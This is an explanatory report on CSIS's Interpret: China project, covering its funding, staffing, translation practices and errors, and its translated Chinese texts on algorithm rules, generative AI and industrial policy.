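# CSIS Interpret: China and the translation of Chinese writing on AI and technology policy

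## What Interpret: China is, who runs it and who pays for it

Interpret: China is a free website that publishes English translations of Chinese speeches, policy documents and articles. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, DC, launched it in February 2022 for policymakers, companies, researchers, journalists and others who want to know what Chinese officials and scholars write. The site has three parts: a library of the translated documents; commentaries under "Analysis", in which outside specialists discuss several newly translated documents on one subject; and features, each of which covers a single theme, such as Beijing's growing belief that the United States is in decline. AI is one of many subjects on the site, along with Taiwan, food security and the war in Ukraine.

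CSIS dates from 1962 and works on defense, foreign policy, economic security and technology, and global development. General Joseph Dunford became its chief executive in 2026, according to iMEdD's *Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS)*. Interpret: China belongs to the Freeman Chair in China Studies, which is both a post at CSIS and the research program around it. Houghton "Buck" Freeman founded the chair in 1994, according to CSIS's *Freeman Chair in China Studies*. Its staff study Chinese leadership politics, ideology and how the party-state (the Chinese Communist Party and the government it directs) makes decisions.

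### Why readers depend on translated texts, and how much a text can carry

Foreigners have few ways to study China other than reading what Chinese institutions and scholars choose to publish, most of it only in Chinese. Tanner Greer, who directs another translation project, the Center for Strategic Translation, told City Journal that China keeps outsiders out of most archives, that officials no longer grant interviews and that even visas are hard to get.

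The US government used to share its own translations of foreign media with the public, but it had stopped by 2020. Cheng (2020), in *China, Open-Source Information, and Transparency*, wrote that material from the Open Source Center, successor to the Foreign Broadcast Information Service, was available only on government-approved computers. Private translators filled part of the gap, unevenly. Carnegie Corporation of New York explains its funding of the project in *Center for Strategic and International Studies, Inc*, a list of its grants to CSIS. It says that the available translations were haphazard and that some documents drew far too much attention simply because someone had translated them. Any library that translates only a selection, including Interpret: China, runs the same risk. The supply of Chinese text on military affairs is also shrinking. War on the Rocks describes rules that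 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, released in February 2025 to restrict what people may share online about the armed forces.

Readers of a translation still have to work out how much authority the original text has, which varies enormously among Chinese texts. Binding rules have the most direct force. The CAC was the lead author of China's rules on recommendation algorithms (the "algorithm provisions"), which have been in force since March 1, 2022. Companies that run such algorithms in China have to obey them, so each clause is good evidence of what the state requires on paper, but weaker evidence of what officials enforce. Drafts that regulators publish for comment are not binding, but they can look almost identical in translation.

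Reports of leadership meetings have great political weight but little legal content. The Politburo, the small group of leaders at the top of the Party, holds "collective study sessions" at which an outside academic or government expert leads a discussion. CSIS's *Translation Tag*, a list of translations on infrastructure, explains that the choice of topic can signal what the leadership considers important. Lower officials take direction from these reports, but a company cannot learn its obligations from them, and they often leave open which ministry will do what.

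A minister's speech is narrower again. It gives one ministry's position, before one audience, and a rival ministry may want something else.

The term "white paper" can confuse newcomers because it covers two kinds of document. The State Council, China's cabinet, issues white papers to state the government's position. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, also publishes white papers, but these are research. They may well show how specialists close to the ministry frame a problem, but the ministry has not adopted their recommendations unless it says so elsewhere.

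Articles by university scholars have the least formal authority and the widest range of opinion. Scholars write in a personal capacity, within the limits of what Chinese editors and censors will allow. Some advise officials and many do not, and readers can seldom tell from an article whether its author does.

Many texts fall between these types. The library has six articles on the US military action in Venezuela from the journal of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, including one by Zhao Hongtu, a researcher there. In the headnote to Zhao's article (the short English summary that staff place above each translation), CSIS first calls the institutes a bureau of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service, and a paragraph later a think tank affiliated with that ministry. The first description would probably lead a reader to treat the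 article as close to an official assessment, while the second leaves more room for Zhao's own opinion. Hindsight can also make a text more important. The same list has a 1989 interview with Xi Jinping, then Party secretary of Ningde, a poor district in Fujian province. Few people outside Fujian had reason to read it at the time.

### From a small series to a library

Before Interpret: China, the Freeman Chair ran a series called "Translating China", for which it commissioned English translations of Chinese speeches, reports and articles that CSIS described as important but largely ignored. In 2021 two foundations gave CSIS money for a larger project, which it first called the Open Source Analysis Project.

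CSIS described the purpose more bluntly before the launch, when it wrote in *Open Source Analysis Project* that the United States faced a "rapidly escalating competition" with China, and that a good strategy would need open-source material to assess Beijing's ambitions, intentions, strengths and weaknesses. Today CSIS gives the goal as "a more objective understanding of China". The two aims are compatible, since understanding a rival helps a government compete with it, but the earlier one helps to explain why so much of the library concerns strategy and security. It also fits the founders' model, the close American study of Soviet leaders during the Cold War, which Moriyasu (2023) reported in *U.S. translation project opens window on China's ambitions, fears* for Nikkei Asia.

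At the time of that report, in March 2023, the archive held 200 translations. *The discursive construction of China in US institutional translation (1979–2025)*, a 2026 article in the translation journal *Babel*, draws on 335 of the project's Chinese texts and their English versions, and argues that CSIS shapes its picture of China mainly by selecting and framing texts. If 335 is close to the whole library, the pace has dropped a lot, from 200 translations in roughly the first year, helped by work done before the launch, to about 135 over the two years or more that followed. The pace has probably slowed, but the corpus may leave documents out.

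The project was still publishing in 2026. Its staff translated the report of an April 28, 2026, study session at which Xi spoke about disaster preparedness, and the Venezuela articles are also recent. There is less evidence for 2025, but the corpus in the *Babel* article includes Chinese texts from that year. The list of commentaries in CSIS's *Interpret*, on the main CSIS website, ends on April 2, 2024, with one on Chinese assessments of AI risk, so a reader who checks only that site could easily think the work stopped long ago. The project's own website has commentaries missing from that list, including ones on Starlink and China's strategy in Latin America. CSIS's *Analysis* gives no dates for them, so it is hard to tell how many are from 2025 or 2026.

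### Directors, staff and advisers

Almost everyone who built the project has left it or no longer appears on its "about" page. An earlier version of that page listed Jude Blanchette, who then held the Freeman Chair, and Seth Jones, head of the CSIS International Security Program, as the two directors. Lily McElwee, a fellow with the Freeman Chair, supported them, and Alexandra Chopenko oversaw program management.

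Blanchette, a specialist in Chinese elite politics, went to RAND, another American research organization, to direct its new China Research Center. RAND announced the move on December 5 in *Jude Blanchette Named Distinguished Tang Chair in China Research* (2024). McElwee now runs the Phoenix Committee on Foreign Relations in Arizona, according to Small Wars Journal's *Lily McElwee*, and keeps only a non-resident post at CSIS. Her CSIS biography still lists her as a co-leader of the project, but that line probably dates from her time in Washington.

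CSIS was slow to rebuild the program. Henrietta Levin, a former State Department and White House official, joined as a senior fellow in June 2025 (CSIS, 2025). On April 13, 2026, sixteen months after Blanchette's move, CSIS (2026) announced that the chair had gone to Edgard Kagan, a retired diplomat who was US ambassador to Malaysia until February 2026.

By August 2026 CSIS named no director for the project. Han Chen, program manager and research associate with the Freeman Chair, manages it. Chen trained as a journalist and worked at Axios and Radio Free Asia before joining CSIS. Some CSIS pages still list Michael Knaak, an earlier program manager, as the contact. An older version of CSIS's *Freeman Chair in China Studies* also listed him, but Chen's name replaced his there between March and June 2026. Kagan is presumably responsible for the project, since it belongs to the Freeman Chair,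 but CSIS does not say so. Jones was still recording podcasts for CSIS in May 2026, but it is unclear whether he still has any part in the project.

The advisory board, by contrast, has the same 23 members in both versions of the "about" page. About half teach at universities, including Susan Shirk of UC San Diego, Taylor Fravel of MIT and Rana Mitter of Harvard. John Culver and Norm Roule are retired from American intelligence. Bill Bishop writes the China newsletter Sinocism, Manoj Kewalramani works at the Takshashila Institution in India, and Scott Kennedy and Bonny Lin work at CSIS. Elsa Kania of the Center for a New American Security is known for her work on the Chinese military's use of AI. No member is listed as holding a post at an institution in China. CSIS does not explain what the board decides or whether it meets.

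### Grants to the project and donors to CSIS

Two foundations have provided nearly all of the project's publicly recorded funding. The Ford Foundation gave $250,000 for the year from June 2021, and Carnegie Corporation of New York (2021) approved $300,000 over two years. (Carnegie Corporation is a grantmaker, separate from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank.) After the site opened, the Ford Foundation made a second grant of $400,000 in May 2022 and raised it to $600,000 in March 2023. That grant ended in April 2025. Carnegie Corporation of New York (2023) approved another $450,000 over two years. The four grants total $1.6 million over about four years, or $400,000 a year, which has to cover translators, staff, events and a website.

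The project's funding since mid-2025 is harder to trace. CSIS names Carnegie Corporation as the project's only current supporter, but the foundation's list of grants to CSIS shows no new grant for translation after 2023. The list does include a $1.2 million grant from June 2025 for work on avoiding miscalculation between the United States and China, which CSIS (2025) announced that the Freeman Chair would share with three other CSIS programs. Neither the foundation nor CSIS mentions Interpret: China in describing this grant. However, the Freeman Chair's share is partly for research on Chinese activities in the Western Hemisphere, and the project has recently published a run of material on Latin America and Venezuela, so the new grant may be paying for the translations. The staff may also still be spending the 2023 money.

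These sums are small relative to CSIS's overall budget. CSIS took in $59.8 million and spent $65.1 million in its 2024 fiscal year, according to tax-filing figures in Impala's *Center for Strategic and International Studies*. The audited accounts in CSIS's *Uniform Guidance Supplementary Financial Report* (2025) put federal grant revenue for that year at $9.5 million. The auditors' schedule itemizes $3.8 million of this, and none of the listed awards is for the translation project. The other $5.7 million came as fixed-price grants, which CSIS does not have to itemize. The project could therefore have received federal money that the accounts don't show, although nothing else suggests that it did.

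CSIS also publishes the names of its general donors. *Our Donors* introduces the current lists, which cover gifts of $5,000 or more in the year to September 30, 2025. *U.S. and Allied/Partner Government* has four governments in the top band, $250,000 and up: the United States, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. China's government is not a donor in any band. *Corporations* has Amazon and Qualcomm in the top band, along with several arms makers, including Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman. Google, Microsoft, Samsung and ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, gave between $100,000 and $249,999, and Nvidia and Meta gave between $50,000 and $99,999. *Foundation and Nonprofit* has Carnegie Corporation and the Ford Foundation in the top band.

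Some of these donors have an obvious stake in American policy on chips and AI, which readers of the library's technology documents may want to know. The lists show who gives to CSIS, but they are not evidence that a donor had a say in which Chinese texts the staff translated or how the headnotes describe them. CSIS states in its *Financial Information* that its policy is to disclose funding for a specific piece of work on the page where that work appears. The only current funder it discloses on the Interpret: China page is Carnegie Corporation.

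## How Chinese documents are chosen, translated and introduced

Interpret: China can translate only a tiny share of what Chinese officials and scholars publish. CSIS says the project's staff choose documents with help from subject specialists, but it does not name the specialists or say who proposes a document and who makes the final decision. It publishes five selection criteria, which it introduces with the word "include", so there may be others.

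1. **Who wrote and published the document.** Staff look at the affiliations of the author, the publisher and the platform, and at their reputations and notable activities. A dull notice on a ministry's website may do better here than a good article by an unknown lecturer.
2. **How widely others cite it.** CSIS does not say whether it means citations in China, abroad or both. Citations by Chinese writers are some evidence of influence in China. Citations by foreigners may only reflect the fact that an English version already exists.
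3. **Whether it gives insight into the spectrum of debate.** This lets in minority opinions, which the first two criteria would tend to keep out.
4. **Whether it represents the "official line" or makes a new argument that might affect policy.** These are nearly opposite reasons for choosing a text.
5. **Whether its author means to signal a position to readers in China or abroad.** Staff usually have to infer this, since officials rarely announce that they are signaling.

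The criteria are sensible, but an editor could use them to justify selecting almost any document on Chinese policy. None of them requires a text to be typical, so ten articles from the library on one subject are not a representative sample of Chinese opinion on it.

CSIS also does not say which criterion each document met. *Chinese Assessments of AI*, by Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German think tank, and Rogier Creemers of Leiden University, comments on four newly translated texts: a journal article about ChatGPT, a CAICT white paper on AI-generated content, remarks by a vice minister of science and technology, and the report of a State Council meeting. CSIS presumably chose the State Council report to show the official line and the journal article to show the spectrum of debate, but it puts all four texts in one numbered list, with the journal article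 first.

### From the Chinese text to the library page

The translators generally follow the Chinese sentence by sentence. They sometimes add an explanation in square brackets where a foreign reader might get lost. In its translation of *Algorithmic Recommendations Can Finally Be Turned Off*, an article about the algorithm provisions, CSIS adds the names China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom to the phrase "the three main operators". The translators also keep some Chinese terms beside the English ones, which is especially useful in legal writing. In an article on a copyright suit by the video company iQIYI against ByteDance, CSIS prints the Chinese for "should have known" and "presumed to know", because the author's argument depends on the difference.

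The translators are less consistent about mistakes in the original. The Chinese text of CSIS's *A Reshaped World?*, the ChatGPT article, gives "Promote Learning" as the English name of a technique for steering language models. The translator corrected this to "prompt learning" without a note. That is surely what the authors meant, but the correction removes a small clue to how well they know the technology. The Chinese text of the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Standardized Algorithm Recommendations* cites Article 19 of the algorithm provisions both for services to the elderly and for a system that sorts algorithms into grades. One of the two citations is probably wrong, but the translator kept both without a note.

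The translators also make mistakes. In the article on switching off recommendations, the Chinese text describes consultants from Facebook, Google and Twitter supporting Donald Trump's 2016 "campaign". The English version calls it a "re-election campaign", although Trump had not yet held office.

Staff then build a page for the document. It opens with the Chinese and English titles and the headnote, which is usually one to three sentences long. Below these are links to PDFs of the original and the translation. The text itself follows, with each English paragraph beside its Chinese source, so anyone who reads Chinese can quickly check a doubtful sentence. The Chinese PDF preserves the original if the publisher takes it down.

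A citation line at the foot of the page gives the authors' names in Chinese characters and Roman letters, both titles, the place of publication and the date of the original, but the translation is undated. The commentary by Arcesati and Creemers shows when it was last modified, but the library pages for the ChatGPT and algorithm articles do not, so someone who quotes them cannot tell whether staff have changed the wording since. CSIS acknowledges that translation often requires subjective judgments and invites readers to report errors by email.

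CSIS does not say who the translators are. The project's "about" page lists its advisers but no translators, and the pages for the articles on ChatGPT and algorithms name none. Toner, Creemers and Webster (2022), by contrast, put their names to *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions*, a translation for DigiChina, a project at Stanford University. The CSIS pages also do not mention machine translation, so outsiders cannot tell whether its staff translate from scratch, correct a machine's draft or do some of each.

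### One article, checked against the Chinese

CSIS's *What Topics Can Be Discussed in the China-U.S. Artificial Intelligence Dialogue* is a translation of a short article by Wang Yifan and Zhu Rongsheng, whom CSIS describes as researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing. The magazine *World Affairs* published the original on January 1, 2024, nearly seven weeks after Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed in California to set up government talks on AI.

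Wang and Zhu begin with the warnings of 2023, when industry figures called for a pause in AI development and compared the danger to nuclear weapons and pandemics. They write that AI has yet to show destructive power on the scale of nuclear weapons, and that the idea of a super-intelligent AI wiping out humanity is partly science fiction. But people around the world expect the major powers to cooperate to keep the technology under control, and Wang and Zhu think China and the United States have a duty to respond.

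Wang and Zhu divide the possible topics into traditional security, meaning military matters, and non-traditional security, which includes crime, terrorism and threats to privacy. On military AI, they think the two governments could volunteer more information about their positions and discuss how to prevent crises and arms races, but they doubt that an arms control agreement will come soon. They point to an American declaration on military AI from February 2023. A revised version, which 46 countries had backed by November, dropped the passage on keeping humans in charge of nuclear launches. Wang and Zhu think it was dropped because nuclear forces are sensitive, the technology is widespread and inspections are difficult.

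Wang and Zhu see more room for agreement in non-traditional security. Both governments want people to control machines, oppose discrimination in AI products and believe AI should improve human well-being. The two governments could therefore try to write common principles, perhaps starting from the Global AI Governance Initiative that China issued in October 2023. Wang and Zhu also suggest that they share their experience of regulating AI at home, compare methods for identifying AI-generated video and text, act together against crime and terrorism, and avoid misusing export controls in ways that disrupt the AI supply chain.

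The English conveys this argument, and the long passage on military AI is accurate, but the two columns differ in several places.

| Subject | Chinese, translated closely | English in the library |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive of Stability AI | Mostaque (surname only) | "Alex Mostaque" |
| Signatories of the Bletchley Declaration, from the UK's 2023 AI summit | 28 countries and regions, including China, the US, the EU and Australia | The same four "and 28 other countries and regions" |
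| What the signatories agreed | Each to draw up technical safety measures | To "develop technical safety measures" |
| Chinese and American documents on AI | The two countries have each issued several | The two countries have issued "multiple documents" |
| Warning by 350 executives and experts | "Extinction-type" risk | "Existential" risk |
| Advice from the UN secretary-general | Take experts' warnings seriously | Take the warnings seriously |
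| Subject of several summits in 2023 | Arms control and governance | "Control and governance" |

Some of these slips hardly matter. The translator must have guessed at the first name of Stability AI's then chief, Emad Mostaque, and got it wrong, but the argument doesn't depend on it. The missing "experts'" and "arms" don't matter much either, since the article mentions arms control again later. But giving the number of signatories as 32 instead of 28 is a plain factual error that would embarrass anyone who quoted it.

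The omission of "each" is more serious because it happens twice in an article about cooperation. In the Chinese, the signatories of the declaration each draw up their own safety measures, and Beijing and Washington each have their own documents on AI. A reader of the English could easily think the measures and documents were joint.

"Existential" changes the meaning as well. People who work on AI safety often use "existential risk" to include disasters that humanity survives but never recovers from. The Chinese word, *miejue*, means extinction, and Wang and Zhu use it again two sentences later, when they dismiss the idea that AI will wipe people out. They are rejecting what the executives warned about, but English readers can easily miss this because the translation uses two different words.

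The worst problems are in the headnote, which some people will read instead of the article. In it, CSIS writes that Wang and Zhu favor talks on applying AI against crime and terrorism. In the article, they propose that the two countries fight crime and terrorism together, so that irresponsible uses of technology do not disrupt political stability and public safety. The headnote turns AI from something that criminals and terrorists might misuse into a tool for the police. An American official could easily support the article's proposal but balk at the headnote's version, which sounds like help for Chinese surveillance.

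CSIS also says Wang and Zhu find "some consensus on basic principles" in defense, but they discuss the shared principles under non-traditional security. On defense, they list only points on which the two sides might agree, although they mention 11 principles on autonomous weapons from UN talks in 2019.

Finally, CSIS's three-sentence summary leaves out the request about export controls. An American negotiator would want to know about it, because it is the only item on the list that is plainly a complaint about American policy, even though Wang and Zhu do not name the United States there.

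### Titles and authors

The algorithm provisions have one Chinese title but at least two English titles in the library. The article that CSIS attributes to the CAC uses "Provisions on the Administration of Algorithm-generated Recommendations for Internet Information Services", while the articles on switching recommendations off and on iQIYI's lawsuit use "Provisions on the Administration of Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendations". DigiChina uses a third title. A search for one exact title will miss documents that use another, and a newcomer could well conclude that China has several sets of rules. Although the Chinese term is the same throughout, one sentence in the CAC article also uses "the Regulations", a word that translators often keep for higher-ranking rules from the State Council.

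That article's translated title, "Standardized Algorithm Recommendations", is also misleading because it suggests that the recommendations have been standardized. The Chinese means something like "regulating algorithmic recommendation", and the translator renders the same verb as "regulate" in the body of the article.

It is also unclear who wrote the article. CSIS calls it a publication by the CAC in the headnote and files it under that agency in its index of sources, but names no individual author in either place or in the citation line. The citation line lists the CAC where other articles have the name of a journal, so the agency may have published the article without writing it. If the CAC wrote it, the article is close to an official reading of the rules, but if an outside lawyer wrote it for the CAC's website, it is one expert's opinion that the agency was willing to publish. Without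 a byline, the safest description is "published by the CAC".

CSIS also misnames a law in the index, where it writes that the CAC helped to draft the "Data Protection Law". CSIS could mean either China's Data Security Law or its Personal Information Protection Law, both of which appear under their usual names in the translated article.

For the ChatGPT article, the problem is how the authors' jobs are described. In the headnote, CSIS credits "scholars from Huaqiao University", whom the citation line names as Huang Rihan and Yao Haolong. The page with the commentary by Arcesati and Creemers describes Huang as a professor of journalism and communication at the Central University for Nationalities and Yao as a master's student at Huaqiao. Huang may have changed jobs between the article's publication in June 2023 and the commentary in April 2024, so both descriptions could have been right at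 the time. But by using the word "scholars", CSIS still obscures that one of the two was a student. Since affiliation is the first of CSIS's criteria, a reader might expect more care with it.

### Selection and framing across the library

A few articles cannot show whether the library as a whole has a slant. *The discursive construction of China in US institutional translation (1979–2025)*, the *Babel* article, is an attempt to find out from 335 pairs of texts. The researchers looked for patterns across genres, topics, authors, sources and CSIS's document tags. They also used concordances, which list each occurrence of a word with the words around it, and read the texts in light of the politics of their time, a method linguists call the discourse-historical approach.

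The researchers call CSIS's selection and framing of texts "translation-as-curation", and conclude that it contributes more to the library's ideological slant than systematic differences between the Chinese originals and their English translations. Across the library, China appears mainly as a geopolitical and security competitor or as a developing economy, with spikes of attention to Taiwan and military tensions. A tone of grievance, urgency and threat recurs. The translators often preserve that tone, but the researchers argue that CSIS can still redirect it by how it frames a text.

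This is consistent with CSIS's stated criteria for choosing documents, which are their authors' standing, their influence on policy and the signals they send. Texts that meet those criteria are likely to be about power and strategy. The dispute is over whether the resulting selection is "objective", as CSIS says it aims to be. The *Babel* corpus can't settle that, because all 335 texts come from the library. If rivalry and Taiwan are common topics in Chinese international relations journals, they would also be common in a fair selection. To show that CSIS distorts the picture, someone would have to compare its choices with the documents it passed over.

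The study is even less useful on AI. The researchers group the images of China they found under security threat, economic and industrial power, diplomacy, culture and maritime disputes. AI documents could belong under either of the first two, but a pattern across 335 texts on every subject does not show whether those on AI are more alarming or less accurate than the rest. The lack of a systematic difference between the Chinese and English also does not rule out slips in a single document, as the Wang and Zhu article shows.

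The headnotes to the AI articles also vary in their slant. CSIS puts the global balance of power first in its headnote to the ChatGPT article, as the *Babel* researchers might predict, but so do Huang and Yao. In its headnote to Wang and Zhu, CSIS omits their complaint about export controls and makes them sound more conciliatory than they are.

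## What the library contains on AI, technology policy and export controls

CSIS lists the translated documents on the Interpret: China website, ten to a page. One page from each of the technology, AI and innovation lists gives 21 different documents, so the library probably holds more. None of the 21 is a law or regulation, although several explain one. Most date from 2022 to 2024, and they cover algorithm rules, generative AI, or industrial and trade policy.

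### Algorithm rules, 2022

Recommendation algorithms choose which videos, news stories and products an app shows to each user. Four articles from early 2022 discuss the algorithm provisions. All four authors support regulation, and they differ mainly over whether these rules will work.

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) published the most official of the four on March 3, 2022, two days after the provisions took effect. Its unnamed author finds four principles in them:

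- Law should absorb ethics. The provisions ban models that push users into addiction or overspending, and they make companies set up ethics reviews, which regulators added after the draft of August 2021.
- Government, companies, industry bodies and citizens should govern algorithms together.
- The state should sort algorithms by type and risk, and regulate them accordingly.
- Security and development deserve equal weight.

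The third principle has lasted longest in AI policy. Some services have "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities", which roughly means that they could sway opinion or bring people together to act. The author sees a national security risk in such services, so their providers must also file details of the algorithm with the regulator and assess it themselves. The author calls filing a flexible form of governance because the state collects information, publishes some of it and gives companies a reason to regulate themselves. But the author concedes that the system still needs more detail.

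A legal scholar at Renmin University in Beijing, writing shortly before the provisions took effect, sorts them by the harm each addresses. The first harm in the CSIS translation is labeling, where a company tags users by interest and sells to them accordingly. The provisions forbid tags based on illegal or harmful keywords. The draft had also banned discriminatory or biased tags, but regulators dropped that clause. The scholar approves because the wording was too vague to apply.

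The second harm, manipulation, includes news feeds that show people only what they already like, and delivery apps that press riders so hard that the riders cause traffic accidents. After a widely read exposé in 2020, the delivery company Meituan replaced its exact arrival times with a window. The provisions now require any platform that dispatches workers to protect their pay and rest. Discrimination, the third harm, mostly means charging customers different prices according to their habits. In a survey the scholar cites, 73% of respondents opposed this practice.

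An IT professional who wrote about switching recommendations off is more skeptical. Article 17 obliges companies to let users turn off personalized recommendations or choose ones that ignore their personal characteristics. In the CSIS translation, the writer says the big apps added a switch, but that even an expert looking for it needed some time to find it. The writer suggests that regulators consider requiring users' express permission first, as European privacy law does for cookies.

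The same author also doubts that regulators can check whether companies really audit their algorithms. In a simple statistical model, each fact about a user has a visible weight, so an auditor can trace a prediction back to the facts behind it. Deep learning passes those facts through many layers of calculation, and the values in between often correspond to nothing in the real world. Even engineers may not know why the model works. An illegal post immediately proves that a company's checks failed, but the effects of a recommendation algorithm only show up statistically, across many users and over a long time.

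The last article, by the director of the Competition Law Research Center at Nankai University, is about a lawsuit. iQIYI, which owned the online rights to the hit television drama *Story of Yanxi Palace*, sued ByteDance because users of its Toutiao app had uploaded clips that the app then recommended to others. ByteDance replied that it only provided storage. According to the CSIS translation, a Beijing court ordered ByteDance to pay 2 million RMB, including 500,000 for legal costs.

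iQIYI's warning letters had not given the addresses of the clips, so ByteDance could argue that it did not know about them. The court decided that it should have known, given the drama's popularity, the number of views and the way its own algorithm promoted the clips. Deleting some of them was not enough either, because large numbers kept appearing. The author agrees that platforms with this much control need a stronger duty of care, but worries that it would also give them a reason to restrict what users can choose.

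The English version of this article describes the algorithm provisions as about to take effect, but in the Chinese version they are already in effect, so the article probably dates from March 2022 or later.

### Generative AI, 2022 to 2024

CAICT, the research institute under the industry ministry, published its *Artificial Intelligence-Generated Content (AIGC) White Paper* in September 2022, two months before the launch of ChatGPT. It wrote the paper with a research arm of the online retailer JD.com, although CSIS names only CAICT in the headnote. The library has only an excerpt, which starts with the part on applications.

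The examples show well what Chinese specialists expected from the technology before chatbots became the main focus. A program at China's earthquake agency compiled and sent out a news report within seven seconds of a 2017 earthquake. Cosmetics brands used virtual presenters to sell products for almost nine hours from midnight, while the human presenters were off. Producers of a television drama replaced the lead actor's face after an academic scandal. The tone is enthusiastic, and some of the figures are questionable. CAICT claims, without naming a source, that 70% of visits to 3D online shops end in a sale, nine times the industry average. The excerpt focuses on benefits, but CAICT may have discussed risks in the parts of the paper that CSIS left out.

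In June 2023 Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology who later led China's delegation to the Bletchley summit, spoke in much grander terms in a keynote at an AI conference in Beijing. The library has a report of the speech, *Brain-Computer Intelligence and Human-Computer Collaboration are Important Directions for AI Development*, from National Business Daily, a newspaper CSIS describes as state-owned. Wu said that ChatGPT had brought general AI closer and would change intellectual work, business models and the global economy. He expected closer links between brains and computers to produce new forms of intelligence, including "superintelligence", which would be more valuable and more disruptive. He ended by calling for international cooperation.

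A vice minister's mention of superintelligence is striking, and CSIS leaves it out of the headnote. But it comes from a reporter's summary of a conference speech and isn't tied to any policy. The translation also makes Wu sound more mystical than he was. Its "four-dimensional space" is, in the Chinese, a space with four parts: people, the physical world, intelligent machines and virtual information.

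The report of a January 2024 State Council meeting has more political weight but contains much less about AI. According to the CSIS headnote, the meeting also covered rural development, food delivery and capital markets. It called for better use of AI in manufacturing.

The library's main text on jobs is *How to View the Impact of AI on Employment?* by Cai Fang, a prominent labor economist at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. It probably dates from about 2024, judging by its place in the AI list. Cai treats disruption as inevitable and recommends better social welfare and changes to household registration, the system that ties many public services to a person's registered home.

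Cai has since gone further than he did in the library's article. In February 2026 he argued that AI would match or exceed human intelligence in the not-too-distant future and increasingly replace all human jobs, according to Lawfare, an American website on law and national security. He wanted Beijing to spend more on welfare and explore a universal basic income. In June he proposed living wages and pensions for all older people, regardless of their contributions, according to Pekingnology's *Cai Fang's prescription for AI job disruption in China*.

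### Huang and Yao on ChatGPT and national security

In an article published in the *Journal of International Security Studies* on June 28, 2023, Huang Rihan and Yao Haolong thought that scholars had paid too much attention to ChatGPT's effect on universities and too little to national security. In the CSIS translation, their argument starts from three kinds of power. Technical power comes from the technology itself, institutional power from influence over international systems and standards, and discursive power from dominance over what people say and believe.

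Huang and Yao think generative AI matters most for the third kind. Whoever sets a model's algorithms can influence what it takes in and tends to put out. Users meet the result in an ordinary conversation, so they are less likely to notice any political influence than in a newspaper or broadcast. Bias can enter by accident, because the internet is full of prejudice that developers cannot completely remove from their data. A country that dominates international data networks could also introduce bias deliberately by planting false material in the databases that models learn from, and those models would pass the country's outlook on to their users.

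Conversations also reveal a lot about the people who have them. Huang and Yao expect governments to use this information to write propaganda for particular groups and to build profiles of foreign leaders from their speeches.

They describe a plausible mechanism but give no example of a government planting data this way. As evidence that ChatGPT is biased, they report that some users found it belittled Black women and certain politicians. Their evidence of state manipulation is mainly a general complaint that the United States uses its influence over international media to spread a negative image of China.

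They also see a domestic threat. Cheap fake videos would let social groups compete with the state over "the right to interpret the truth", and people might stop believing even accurate official statements. Technology companies, which control the data and algorithms, could take over public services and "hijack" national power. Officials might leak government documents by entering them into a model.

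Their second main argument is that AI widens inequality between countries. A country that leads in algorithms or computing power can use that lead to develop other technologies faster. Poorer countries compete mostly through cheap labor and natural resources, and AI reduces the demand for labor. They can either learn from the leading countries and become more dependent on them, or keep accepting the industries that richer countries no longer want. Training large models takes years of investment, and Huang and Yao think limits on the chip trade make catching up even harder.

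The translator describes this as a world of AI "haves" and "have-nots". In the Chinese, Huang and Yao contrast "high ground" with "low valleys", so quoting the English phrase as theirs would be inaccurate. The phrase summarizes their argument fairly, but it may remind English readers of nuclear weapons treaties, where it is common.

The article also covers crime, unemployment and war. Huang and Yao expect armies to use models like GPT-4 to identify targets, advise commanders and manage supplies. They also expect propaganda aimed at enemy civilians to become more convincing, and governments to blame foreign enemies for unrest at home, further reducing trust between countries.

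They propose that China respond abroad by sharing its technology. Members of a new regional body, the "General Large Model R&D Cooperation Organization", would sign data-sharing agreements and build a common database under a joint team of experts. China would then develop applications to suit each country, such as disaster warnings, through joint ventures or in exchange for resources. The Chinese government would provide guarantees, and leading Chinese companies would provide technical support. China would also train local specialists.

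Huang and Yao say openly that their plan would win China friends among developing countries, break up what they call an American "Technological Democratic Alliance", and give China more influence over technical standards. The plan would leave many countries dependent on Chinese models, companies and standards, even though Huang and Yao object to one country's technology shaping everyone else's choices.

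At home they want a national AI committee, more basic research and clearer rules on training data. They also want a government team to inspect generative AI services regularly and score the developers, whose scores would affect their credit ratings and tax breaks. The committee's purpose is hard to follow in the English. The Chinese uses an idiom, nine dragons managing the water, to mean that too many agencies share one job, but the translation says the committee would solve "the issue of an overall governing force".

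The article usefully shows how two academics connected AI with Chinese worries about information and dependence in mid-2023, but it is less reliable on facts. For example, Huang and Yao put China's shortage of large-model specialists at nearly 30 million, which is hard to believe for a research field.

### Industrial policy, chips and sanctions

Official texts in the library describe technological self-reliance as a long-term goal. On February 21, 2023, Xi Jinping presided over a Politburo study session on the subject, and CSIS notes in its headnote that the session stressed basic research. The library also has recommendations on data law from a department of the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency.

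Jin Zhuanglong, then the industry minister, set out a policy called "new industrialization" in a January 2024 interview and a longer article. CSIS summarizes it as a plan to upgrade manufacturing with digital and other new technologies, strengthen the industries where China already leads, and help small companies that could benefit from AI. The policy fits the State Council's emphasis on AI in factories.

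The Party's Central Committee adopted a broad program of reforms at its Third Plenum in July 2024. Two publishing houses, one under the Party's propaganda department and the other under its personnel department, then compiled questions and answers to explain the program to readers in China. CSIS translated excerpts on technology upgrading, supply chain security, military reform and other subjects. The excerpts show how the Party wanted people to understand its decisions, so they carry more authority than any scholar's article in the library. But CSIS chose them, so they are a poor guide to how prominent technology is in the full document.

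Most of the library's material on American restrictions comes from scholars. CSIS lists two commentaries on their work, both published in 2023. The first, from June 14, is on countersanctions, and CSIS says it covers Chinese views of American sanctions and how Beijing could respond if it became a target. The second, from October 3, is on de-risking, which means reducing dependence on China in sensitive areas without cutting all economic ties.

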